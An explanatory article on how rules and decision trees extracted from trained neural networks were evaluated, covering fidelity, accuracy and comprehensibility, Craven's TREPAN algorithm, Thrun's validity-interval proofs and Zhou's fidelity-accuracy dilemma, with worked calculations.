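# Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility: how rules extracted from neural networks were judged

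## What is rule extraction, and on what criteria was its output judged?

Rule extraction produces a readable description, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that approximates what a trained neural network does. Machine learning researchers took it up in the late 1980s and worked on it throughout the 1990s. Neural networks had by then proved more accurate than rule-learning programs on a number of tasks, but nobody could tell by inspecting a trained network how it reached its decisions. Researchers hoped to keep the accuracy and also explain the decisions. Different methods gave different rules, so researchers needed ways to score them and settled mainly on fidelity (agreement with the network), accuracy (correctness on the task) and comprehensibility (how well people can read, understand and use the rules).

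### From weights to rules

A classifier is a program that assigns each example to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a patient to "disease" or "okay". A neural network does this with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function that typically maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which store everything the network learns, until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

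*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives three reasons why the numbers in a trained network are hard to read. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of them. The effect of one input may depend on the values of the others. And the hidden units, which sit between input and output, often represent concepts jointly, so a feature with a clear meaning to a doctor appears only as a pattern across many units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

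Craven illustrated the translation of a network into rules with an example small enough to check by hand. The network has one output unit and five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output is "yes" when the total exceeds zero. If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, since x3 can only raise it and x4 has no effect. This gives the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes". The rule needs the condition "not x5" because the total falls to −3 when x5 is true and x3 is false. Two more rules, "x1 and x2 and x3" and "x1 and x3 and not x5", complete an exact description of the network.

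In principle, a finite set of such rules can describe any network whose inputs and outputs take discrete values, but the rules are hard to find because there are so many candidates. Each of n yes/no features can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent. This gives 3ⁿ possible rules, which is 243 for five features and more than 200 trillion for thirty.

Rules that join their conditions with "and" can also be clumsy. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold, so 2-of-{a, b, c} means "a and b, or a and c, or b and c". All three rules for the small network contain x1 and two of the conditions x2, x3 and "not x5", so the single rule "x1 and 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}" can replace them. The saving can be much larger with more conditions, since a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 conjunctions.

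A decision tree arranges the conditions as a sequence of tests. An example starts at the root, the test at each internal node determines which branch it follows, and the leaf it reaches gives its class. In a tree Craven invented for heart disease, the root tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram, and nodes further down test sex and whether cholesterol exceeds 200. A tree can represent the five-input network above with six tests on single features, or with two tests if one of them may be an M-of-N condition. TREPAN, the algorithm Craven developed with Jude Shavlik, builds trees with M-of-N tests by querying a network.

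Extracting a tree from a network, instead of learning one directly from the data, is worthwhile for tasks on which the network classifies new examples better. Craven argued that no learning method is best for every problem, and that several comparisons had found tasks on which networks outperformed the common rule and tree learners in this way.

### Expert systems and the demand for explanations

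The preference for if-then rules came from expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by people. A user could ask such a program how it had reached a conclusion and get a trace of the rules it had applied. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) cites the 1977 view of Davis and colleagues that even limited explanations were essential if users were to accept these systems.

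In 1988 Stephen Gallant described "connectionist expert systems", in which a neural network replaced the written rules. The network left no trace of rules to explain its inferences, so Gallant added a routine that extracted rules from a simple network. Zhou, in *Rule Extraction* (2004), treats this routine as the origin of the field. Also in 1988, Saito and Nakano published a medical diagnostic system built on a network, with their own extraction method. According to Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, early studies of what networks represented internally had been tied to particular domains, and researchers turned to expert-system rules as a more general form of knowledge.

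Saito and Nakano's method, which Craven describes in detail, shows why extracted rules needed scoring. It searched candidate rules from shortest to longest, and it limited the number of conditions and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data to keep the search manageable. To test a rule, it switched on the inputs that the rule required to be true and switched off all the others, then switched on the inputs that the rule required to be false. It accepted the rule if the network predicted the class in the first case but not in the second. If the correct rule is "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4" but the limit allows only two negated conditions, the method may accept "x1 and not x2 and not x3", which mispredicts the network's output when x4 is true.

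Gallant's later procedure, from 1993, avoided the earlier method's risk of producing rules that contradicted the network. It worked out the range of values each unit could take, given the conditions in the rule, and accepted only rules that held across the whole range. However, it could miss the most general rules and return correct rules with more conditions than they needed. A reader who saw only the rules could not tell whether they contradicted the network or included unnecessary conditions.

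Expert systems were less clear than the comparison suggests. Diederich lists the known complaints that rule traces were repetitive, referred to internal calculations and often gave the wrong level of detail. A badly organised rule base with hundreds of conditions per rule explained very little, and in his view the large rule sets extracted from networks had the same problem.

### What the rules were for

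Craven defined rule extraction as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". An earlier definition, in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, was stricter in that the description should classify examples "in the same way" as the network. The later definition allows for approximation, because a readable description will usually be one. Neither definition requires the rules to follow the steps by which the network makes its predictions.

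He gave five reasons for wanting a comprehensible model. One is validation, because people who have to rely on a system, such as one for medical diagnosis, want to see how it reaches its decisions. Another is discovery, since a network may pick up a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, and a readable model lets people examine it. Explanation is a more modest aim, because justifying a single decision may not require describing the whole model. A readable model can also suggest better features, or ways of describing the examples, which can make the next model more accurate. The last reason is refinement. Some networks started from an incomplete human theory of the problem and corrected it in training, and the people who wrote the theory can make little use of the corrections unless they can read them.

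These purposes do not all require the same rules. Someone validating a diagnostic network needs rules that describe what it will do, including its mistakes, while a biologist looking for regularities in DNA wants rules that are true of DNA.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the field its common vocabulary. It was prompted by the concern that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. The reasons it gave for extracting rules, as Diederich restates them, overlap with Craven's but are more concerned with engineering. They include safety-critical uses, such as air traffic control and power plants, and anticipating cases in which a network trained on unrepresentative data will go wrong. They also include software verification, with the reservation that extracted rules do not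 prove that a network meets its specification but give an engineer something to compare with it.

Craven took his definition of "comprehensible" from the 1983 comprehensibility postulate of Ryszard Michalski, a machine-learning researcher. Michalski wanted the results of machine learning to be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. Their components should make sense as single "chunks" of information, be directly interpretable in natural language, and relate quantities and qualities in an integrated way. This standard concerns meaning and familiarity and sets no limit on length, and an expert would have to judge whether a given rule set met it. Craven cautiously called ease of understanding a "purported" advantage of rules and trees.

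### The 1995 framework

All the scores depend on dividing the data into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which is held back from training and, for extracted rules, from extraction as well. Otherwise a program could score perfectly by storing its training examples. When data were scarce, researchers often used cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, repeated this until each part had served once as the test set, and averaged the results. Craven estimated both accuracy and fidelity either this way or on a single test set.

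Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules, which Zhou and Diederich both restate. Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share of unseen examples that the rules classify correctly. Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training runs classify unseen examples alike. Comprehensibility here depends on the number of rules and the number of antecedents (conditions in the "if" part) in each rule.

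The definitions are less settled than they look. In Diederich's account, faithful rules mimic the network "by capturing all of the information represented" in it. This demands far more than agreement on a set of test examples, which is what researchers usually measured. Consistency depends on the network as well as on the extraction method. If two training runs produce networks that disagree, rules faithful to each must disagree too. The definition of comprehensibility replaces Michalski's expert with a size count, which does not test whether people understand the rules.

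Rule quality was one of five axes on which the survey compared extraction methods. Barakat and Diederich (2005) point out in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that this axis is used to evaluate the rules themselves, while the others are used to evaluate the algorithm that produced them. Expressive power is the type of rule a method can produce, such as plain conjunctions or M-of-N rules. Portability is how many kinds of network the method suits. Duch's list in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* has special training schemes instead of portability, which is a similar criterion because a method that works only on specially trained networks is not very portable. Duch also adds the treatment of linguistic variables as a separate axis.

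Algorithmic complexity is the amount of computation that rule extraction requires. Diederich cites 1996 proofs by Mostefa Golea that two problems are hard in the worst case: finding the smallest set of conjunctive rules equivalent to a trained network, and finding the best M-of-N rule, even for a single-layer network. Practical methods therefore relied on shortcuts, and the quality of their rules still had to be measured.

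Translucency, the remaining axis, is how much a method looks inside the network. "Pedagogical" methods give the network examples and record only its outputs, while "decompositional" methods read the weights and write rules for each unit, then combine them. The survey's term for mixtures of the two was "eclectic". Towell and Shavlik explained in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that reading the weights requires assuming that each unit is always nearly on or nearly off, and that training has not much changed what the unit stands for.

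Three years later, the same group's *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the scheme to more kinds of network and to forms of explanation other than rules. The main addition was recurrent networks, which carry information over from one step of a sequence to the next. Researchers had been translating these into finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states. Such methods neither worked unit by unit nor treated the network as a black box, so, as Zhou reports, the group put them in a new category, "compositional". The group also conceded that the field had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results" and still needed a consistent theory.

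Craven proposed a different list of criteria for extraction methods: comprehensibility, fidelity, scalability to networks with many inputs, units and connections, and generality, meaning that the method requires no special training or particular network design. The last two correspond roughly to algorithmic complexity and portability in the survey. The list omits consistency and accuracy, although Craven elsewhere treats accuracy as usually the most important property of a learned model, and his experiments report the extracted trees' accuracy on test examples alongside their fidelity and size. The omission of accuracy fits his definition of the task, in which the rules describe the network and whether they are right about the world is a separate question. The 1995 framework treats both fidelity and accuracy as qualities of the same rule set, an approach Zhou later attacked.

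Craven was also more specific than the survey about comprehensibility. He named the readers, writing that the descriptions should be comprehensible "by experts in the domain". In his results, though, he measured comprehensibility by the size of the tree, counting internal nodes and references to features.

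## How is a rule set's fidelity to its network measured?

Measuring fidelity requires only two sets of answers, the network's and the rules'. Zhou writes the score as

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

where X is the test set, f_N(x) is the class that the network assigns to example x, and f_R(x) is the class that the rules assign. The formula for accuracy is the same except that the correct class takes the place of f_N(x). Since the correct class does not appear in the fidelity formula, fidelity can be measured on examples whose correct class nobody knows.

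Suppose a network and the rules extracted from it each classify ten patients:

| Patient | Network | Rules | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | yes |
| 2 | disease | disease | yes |
| 3 | disease | okay | no |
| 4 | okay | disease | no |
| 5 | okay | okay | yes |
| 6 | okay | okay | yes |
| 7 | okay | okay | yes |
| 8 | okay | okay | yes |
| 9 | okay | okay | yes |
| 10 | okay | okay | yes |

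They differ on patients 3 and 4, so the probability of disagreement is 2/10 and fidelity is 80%.

### Agreement by chance

The network in the table classifies seven of the ten patients as okay, so a rule set with no conditions, which calls every patient okay, would have a fidelity of 70%. A score of 80% is only ten percentage points higher.

Chance agreement becomes a bigger problem as one class becomes more common. Suppose two independent classifiers each predict the majority class 90% of the time. They both predict it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both predict the other class in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% of cases. If one of them always predicted the majority class, they would agree on 90%.

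Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value this difference could take. In the table, the network and the rules each predict "disease" three times in ten, so chance would give 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% agreement. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Craven reported fidelity as a raw percentage, so readers need to know how often the network predicted each class to judge how far the agreement exceeds chance.

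### The choice of examples

The score also depends on which examples go into X. In 1993, Towell and Shavlik compared two methods that read rules from a network's weights: MofN, which produces M-of-N rules, and SUBSET, which produces plain conjunctions. They used the examples on which they had trained the network. MofN's rules matched the network on 99% of these examples and SUBSET's on 87% when the task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The figures were 93% and 86% for recognising splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out.

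These numbers allow a fair comparison of the two methods, but they probably overstate the fidelity of both. Both methods' rules matched the network far more often when the network was right than when it was wrong, and a network is seldom wrong about its own training examples.

Craven measured fidelity on held-out test examples for two reasons. The extraction algorithm has not seen these examples, so the estimate is unbiased. They also come from the real distribution of cases, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

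One of his experiments illustrates the first reason. He ran a version of TREPAN that learned only from the network's outputs on the training examples. In two tasks, heart disease and promoters, it soon produced trees that covered the whole training set, so a fidelity score on those examples would have been close to perfect. On the test examples, however, fidelity did not improve steadily as the trees grew and often got worse.

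The second reason can be checked by hand on the five-input network from the previous section, which has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. Suppose the only extracted rule is "if x1 and x2, then yes". It gives the network's answer on 28 of the 32 possible inputs, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all 32 are equally common. All four disagreements occur when x1 is true. If x1 is true in every real case, only 16 inputs can occur, and fidelity falls to 75%, although neither the network nor the rule has changed.

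Researchers can generate any number of artificial examples and get the network's answer for each. These examples can meet Craven's first condition, since the extraction algorithm need not have seen them, but still fail his second. Craven thought examples spread evenly over all possible inputs were useful when someone wants a description that is equally faithful everywhere, as an engineer worried about unusual inputs might. He wanted a short description, and since a short description cannot be right everywhere, he wanted it to be right where real cases are common.

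### How TREPAN builds a tree

Most earlier extraction methods searched through candidate rules and tested each one against the network. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) instead treated extraction as the problem of learning the network's behaviour. Its program produced rules, and used queries to check whether every example in a region of inputs belonged to a given class. TREPAN, which followed, builds a decision tree and queries the network about one example at a time. Such queries take less computation and work with almost any kind of model.

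TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their original labels with the network's answers. If the network misdiagnosed a patient, the tree is meant to give the same misdiagnosis. The network serves as what learning theorists call an "oracle", a source that returns the class of any example submitted to it.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data lower in the tree, because each test divides the examples among its branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to label them. In the thesis experiments, it required at least 10,000 examples at a node before choosing a test or a class, so if only 200 training examples reached the node, it generated another 9,800.

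Each generated example must satisfy every test on the path from the root to the node. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value according to how often it occurs in the training data. For continuous features such as blood pressure, it uses a smoothed estimate of the distribution. It makes a new estimate at a lower node if the training examples there differ significantly from those higher up. Apart from this adjustment, it treats the features as independent, so a generated example may combine values that never occur together in reality.

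To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes, as measured by information gain, which is how much knowing the test's result reduces uncertainty about the class. It then tries to extend this condition into an M-of-N test by adding one condition at a time. Each addition either leaves M alone, so that 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, or raises M by one, which gives 3-of-{x1, x2, x3}. TREPAN keeps the two best candidates at each stage and accepts an extension only if the new test divides the examples in a significantly different way. Finally, it drops any condition whose removal doesn't reduce information gain.

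The order in which the tree grows depends directly on fidelity. Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next, whereas TREPAN always expands the node N with the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)).

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all examples that arrive at the node, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of examples reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 50% of the time. Then reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)) is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the first leaf and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the second, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first. Each product is that leaf's contribution to total disagreement, and the products for all the leaves add up to one minus the whole tree's fidelity.

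TREPAN stops expanding a node when there is enough evidence that the network gives nearly all the examples there the same class. If every example so far has the same class, TREPAN calculates how many are needed to rule out, at a chosen confidence level, that more than a share ε of cases at the node belong to other classes. The number is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is the normal distribution value for that confidence level. For 99% confidence and an ε of 5%, this is 103 examples. If any example has a different class, the node remains open for expansion.

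TREPAN also limits the size of the whole tree, and Craven set this limit at 31 internal nodes. Each expansion produces a slightly larger tree, and TREPAN returns the one with the highest fidelity on a tenth of the training data, set aside for this purpose. Finally, it merges any branches whose leaves all give the same class, which makes the tree smaller without changing its classifications.

Craven also tested a version that grew the tree one level at a time instead of best node first, and its fidelity was about the same in all six of his classification tasks. Growing the best node first mainly gave users finer control over the tree's size.

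### Fidelity in six tasks

Craven chose tasks on which neural networks classified new examples better than ordinary tree learners did. He used ten-fold cross-validation for all of them except protein coding, where he used four folds. For the telephone task, the model was an ensemble of twenty networks.

| Task | Examples | Classes | Test-set fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising protein-coding stretches of bacterial DNA | 20,000 | 2 | 94.1% |
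| Diagnosing heart disease | 303 | 2 | 96.0% |
| Assigning stress to the letters of English words (NETtalk) | 5,438 | 5 | 91.0% |
| Recognising promoters in bacterial DNA | 468 | 2 | 89.1% |
| Diagnosing faults in local telephone lines | 2,686 | 3 | 89.3% |
| Predicting the party of US representatives from their votes | 435 | 2 | 96.8% |

These scores are high, but they are not directly comparable. Two unrelated classifiers that chose each class equally often would agree half the time on a two-class task and a fifth of the time on a five-class one, so 91.0% on NETtalk may well be a greater achievement than 94.1% on protein coding. The data sets also differ greatly in size. A fidelity of 96.0% on heart disease means the trees and the networks disagreed on about 12 patients.

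The figures also depend on TREPAN's settings. The earlier conference paper, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, covered four of the same tasks with smaller samples at each node and a limit of 15 internal nodes. Its fidelity figures are about 1 to 3.5 points lower. Several settings changed between the two sets of experiments, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

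The three lowest scores are all close to 90%, but Craven's further experiments suggest a different cause for each. On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew, so the size limit was keeping it low. On promoters, larger trees hardly helped. The networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, and a small decision tree is poor at representing a decision that depends a little on each of many features. M-of-N tests made the most difference on this task, where a tree with a single M-of-N test had higher fidelity than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time.

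On the telephone task, the generated examples lowered fidelity. It rose from 89.3% to over 95% when Craven switched them off and trained TREPAN on the training examples alone. Many features of a telephone fault are known to depend on one another, but TREPAN's generator mostly didn't model these dependencies, so the tree was fitted partly to the network's outputs for unrealistic faults. Drawing examples evenly from all possible inputs, with no model of the data, lowered fidelity much further.

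Generated examples did help on some other tasks. Without them, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters, and about the same on protein coding and voting. Their value seems to depend on how much real data there is and how closely the generated examples resemble it. Craven could discover the telephone problem because he scored the trees on real examples. A test using examples from the same faulty generator would have had the same fault.

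### When some disagreements matter more than others

Fidelity counts every disagreement between the rules and the network equally, whether the network strongly favoured one class or was almost undecided. In two studies using networks that other researchers had built for their own purposes, Craven looked at where these disagreements occurred.

One network, from Andreas Weigend and colleagues, predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. Its output was a number, but Craven had TREPAN describe only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. With only its first test, the tree agreed with the network on the direction for nearly 80% of the 216 days in the test set, and adding more tests did not improve fidelity significantly.

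He then calculated what a trader would have earned by following each model's prediction every day, with a small charge for each change of position. The tree's profits followed the network's closely throughout the period. The best tree learned directly from the data ended about ten percentage points behind both. Craven explained that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so slight changes in the inputs flipped its answer between "rise" and "fall". The tree missed many of these flips but captured the conditions under which the network predicted a large move.

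The profits support this explanation less than they appear to. At 80% fidelity, the tree and the network disagreed on about 43 of the 216 days, and exactly one of them was right each time. Their overall accuracy differed by only about two days, so each was right on roughly half of the 43. Their gains and losses on those days could therefore have largely cancelled out, even if some of the network's predictions were strong. A more direct test would have compared the size of the network's predictions on days of agreement and disagreement.

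Craven made a comparison of that kind in the elevator study. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained a network to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. Whenever a car approached a floor, the network estimated the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, based on how long passengers would wait, and chose the action with the higher value. Craven recorded 16,623 of its decisions over 30 simulated hours of entirely downward traffic, and TREPAN built a tree from them with only four internal nodes.

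He tested the tree on three more 30-hour runs. Fidelity was 89.4% with downward traffic only, 90.8% with some upward traffic as well, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic. The tree therefore matched the network about equally well under traffic patterns that were not used to extract it.

Craven then plotted the network's two estimates for a random sample of decisions. The tree's disagreements with the network were tightly clustered where the two estimates were nearly equal. When the estimate for one action was clearly higher, the tree almost always chose that action. He suggested that for such problems TREPAN could use three classes, "stop", "continue" and "either", so that the tree would show where the network's estimates were close.

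This is better evidence than the trading profits, because it uses the network's own estimates of how much each choice mattered. But the test decisions all came from runs in which the network controlled the cars. A tree in control would sometimes act differently, leading the cars into situations that were rare or absent in those runs, and the scores don't measure how well it agrees with the network there.

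Rules with a high fidelity percentage can also disagree with the network in serious ways. If rules match a diagnostic network on 97% of patients, the remaining 3% may be borderline cases, or they may be all the patients with one rare disease. Somebody has to examine those cases to find out which.

### Proving agreement

Testing on a sample cannot show that the rules always agree with the network. If the two agree on 300 randomly drawn cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. TREPAN has no theoretical guarantee either. Craven reviewed the mathematical theory of learning decision trees but left open how much computation the algorithm needs to reach a given fidelity.

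Validity-interval analysis can prove that a rule agrees with the network, but only for part of the input space. Thrun used it in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* to prove rules of the form "if each input lies within these limits, the class is C". The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the network gives some input within the limits a different class, and assigns every unit an interval in which its value would then have to lie. It then uses the weights to narrow the intervals, working forward from the inputs and backward from the output. Each narrowing is a linear programming problem, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If the constraints contradict one another, no such input exists, and the rule holds for every input within the limits.

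The previous section's argument for the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then yes" was a small proof of this kind, since it showed that the total could never fall low enough for a "no". In a network with hidden layers, the proof has to work through many units. Gallant's earlier procedure only passed intervals forward. Thrun's adds a backward step that tightens the intervals, so it can confirm some valid rules that Gallant's could not.

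To find rules worth proving, Thrun started from a single example classified by the network and widened the limits in small steps for as long as the proof succeeded. He tried this on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table it stood on, and the rules were meant to separate these from the safe ones. One rule stated that the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other joints. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all possible joint positions.

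The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the space on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 still covered only 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule describes a box with flat sides, so covering the area near the boundary took many small rules. Thrun pointed out that no finite number of rules would cover the whole space. He also doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact.

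Inside a proved region, the rule and the network give the same answer for every input, including those that no test set contains. The proof covers the network but not the arm, so if the network has learned the position of the tip slightly wrongly, a rule that answers "safe" can be proved for a position in which the arm hits the table. The proof also doesn't show whether the network reaches its answers by anything like the conditions in the rule.

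The method gives no information outside the proved regions. It fails to prove some correct rules because it analyzes each layer of weights separately and so allows for combinations of values that the network can never produce. Thrun measured the 84.4% coverage by volume. The rules may apply to a smaller share of the positions a working arm takes up, because an arm that picks things up from a table spends much of its time close to the boundary, where the rules are sparsest.

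## Should extracted rules copy the network's mistakes?

A rule can match its network and still be wrong, as when a rule for a robot arm labels a position "safe" even though the arm would hit the table. Correcting that rule would improve its accuracy but reduce its fidelity to the network. In 2004 Zhou named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that researchers had to choose which of the two to pursue.

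### Zhou's argument

The question came out of a method he and two colleagues had published a year earlier for extracting rules from an ensemble, a group of networks that classify examples jointly. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave high accuracy and moderate fidelity. Fidelity and accuracy are both marks of good rules in the 1995 framework of Andrews and colleagues, so the framework gave no way to decide which configuration was better.

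Zhou's general argument needs only one test example that the network gets wrong. Rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and fidelity if they give the right one. When there are more than two classes, they can also give a third answer and lose both. On examples that the network gets right, the same answer counts towards both scores, so fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong. Rules with 100% fidelity therefore have exactly the network's accuracy, and rules more accurate than the network must disagree with it somewhere.

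He blamed the dilemma on confusing two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is a tool for getting an accurate and readable classifier. Fidelity is irrelevant to this aim, so he would judge the rules only by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand how a trained network works, so he would keep fidelity and drop accuracy. Rules that outperform the network are undesirable in this case because they do not describe what it does.

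Zhou considered the first goal the main one. He reasoned that people use a network because it is more accurate than the alternatives on their problem, and that if another method is more accurate, they should use that. He therefore criticised studies that had concentrated on fidelity or advertised rules with 100% fidelity. Not everyone in the field would have accepted his ranking. Craven defined the task as closely approximating the network, which matches the goal Zhou put second.

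Zhou suspected that the severity of the dilemma depends on the number of training examples, the difficulty of the task and the complexity of the network, but he did not measure it. He left the question to future work, though part of it can be worked out with arithmetic.

### What the scores imply about each other

Let e be the network's error rate, r the rules' error rate, and d the share of examples on which the two disagree, which is one minus fidelity. The rules can be wrong about an example only if the network is wrong about it too or the rules disagree with the network. So r is at most e + d. By the same reasoning e is at most r + d, and d is at most e + r, since two classifiers that are both right cannot disagree. Together these give

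|e − d| ≤ r ≤ e + d.

These bounds follow from the triangle inequality, because the rates of disagreement among the network, the rules and the correct answers behave like distances between three points. The bounds hold for any number of classes, provided all three rates come from the same examples.

In Craven's heart-disease task, the networks correctly classified 84.5% of test patients, and TREPAN's trees agreed with them on 96.0%. Because the trees disagreed with the networks on only 4.0% of patients, their accuracy could differ from the networks' by at most 4 percentage points, which put it between 80.5% and 88.5%. It was 83.2%.

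When there are only two classes and the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. If a is the share of examples on which only the network is right and b is the share on which only the tree is right, then a + b = d, the share on which they disagree. Also, a − b = r − e, the tree's error rate minus the network's. For heart disease, a + b is 4.0% and a − b is 1.3%, so a is 2.65% and b is 1.35%. Of the 12 or so patients on whom they disagreed, the network was right on about eight and the tree on about four. The network misdiagnosed about 47 of the 303 patients, and the tree repeated about 43 of those mistakes.

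The same calculation works for all four of Craven's two-class tasks. The results are approximate because they start from rounded averages.

| Task | Fidelity | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 96.0% | 97% | 91% |
| Voting | 96.8% | 98% | 85% |
| Promoters | 89.1% | 92% | 59% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 96% | 58% |

TREPAN's trees reproduced most of the network's mistakes in every task, but on the two DNA tasks they did not reproduce about four in ten. Someone reading the protein-coding tree to find out where the network fails would have missed these mistakes, even though the tree's fidelity was 94.1%. These omissions barely lower the fidelity score because the network was wrong only 5.9% of the time.

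### Agreement without extraction

The inequality also sets a minimum for fidelity. Since d is at most e + r, any two classifiers must agree on at least 1 − e − r of the examples, even if they are unrelated. Craven also ran C4.5, Ross Quinlan's widely used tree-learning program, on the original data with the correct labels. On protein coding, the networks were right 94.1% of the time and the C4.5 trees 90.4%, so they must have agreed on at least 100 − 5.9 − 9.6 = 84.5% of the examples, although C4.5 had no access to the networks. TREPAN's fidelity of 94.1% is less than ten points above that minimum.

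Agreement between unconnected models can be much higher than the floor. Craven gave no fidelity figures for C4.5, but Dancey (2008) did in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*. Dancey's program ExTree relabels the training data and generates extra examples, much as TREPAN does. On a heart-disease data set, C4.5 trees agreed with the network on 85.8% of test cases and ExTree's trees on 92.3%. On the easy task of telling three species of iris apart, C4.5 agreed with the network on 97.1% and ExTree on 97.0%. A reader who saw only ExTree's 97% would think the extraction was excellent, even though a tree learned without the network did just as well.

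Models tend to agree because the same cases are hard for them. On Dancey's diabetes data, the network was right 77.6% of the time and C4.5 73.2%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 63% of cases, but they agreed on 83.9%. The two-class calculation implies that the C4.5 trees, which learned from the data alone, repeated about 74% of the network's mistakes, compared with about 87% for ExTree's trees. A tree's copying of mistakes therefore needs to be compared with that of a tree that learned from the data alone, even though copied mistakes look like the clearest sign that a tree describes its network.

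Extraction achieved higher fidelity than C4.5 on all of Dancey's twelve data sets except iris. The gain ranged from about one point on a data set of zoo animals to 26 points on one about insect damage to pasture. These gains are a better measure of extraction's contribution than the raw fidelity scores.

### Rules that leave the mistakes out

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, measured how often extracted rules agreed with the network, separately for training examples the network had classified correctly and those it had got wrong. On splice junctions, the rules from their MofN method agreed with the network on 95% of the first group but only 31% of the second. For SUBSET, which produces plain conjunctions, the figures were 87% and 38%. On promoters, SUBSET's rules agreed with the network on 90% and 24%. The published MofN figures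 for promoters contain an error, since agreement of 98% on one group and 10% on the other cannot average 99%, the figure given for all examples together.

MofN's rules thus did not reproduce more than two-thirds of the network's mistakes on splice junctions. The method's retraining step may explain this. MofN first sorts the weights entering each unit into groups of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and deletes the groups that never affect whether the unit is on or off. Because these changes can make the network less accurate, it then retrains the biases, holding the weights fixed, before writing out the rules. This retraining presumably uses the correct labels, which would move the rules towards the correct answers rather than the original network's answers. TREPAN has no such step because it discards the correct labels at the outset.

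The 31% is not directly comparable with the percentages for TREPAN, because it comes from training examples. An example that a network gets wrong even after training on it is likely to be unusual. The splice-junction task also has three classes, so rules that disagree with a network's wrong answer may still be wrong.

Sometimes the rules were more accurate than the network. MofN's rules were more accurate on the splice-junction test examples, although the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the promoter experiment, the rules also made fewer errors than the networks. Zhou lists half a dozen publications that report rules generalising better than the networks they came from.

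Towell and Shavlik attributed the rules' advantage to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples along with the real pattern. Extraction removes small weights, and some of these accidental features with them. They offered three pieces of evidence. When they changed the training procedure on the promoter task to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the rules' advantage disappeared. The rules also showed a smaller gap than the networks between training and test accuracy. Finally, other researchers had found that deleting superfluous parts of a network could improve its results on new data.

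They also tested the idea on artificial problems for which the correct rules are known. In one of these, a figure belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. Their networks started from a human theory of the problem, so they supplied deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules. They then enlarged the training set until the network and the extracted rules had each classified all 432 possible figures correctly. In 12 of the 13 conditions in which the networks could learn the task, MofN's rules needed fewer examples than the network did. Whenever the rules were perfect and the network was not, the network's errors were all on figures outside its training set. These errors came from many small weights that reflected coincidences in the training data.

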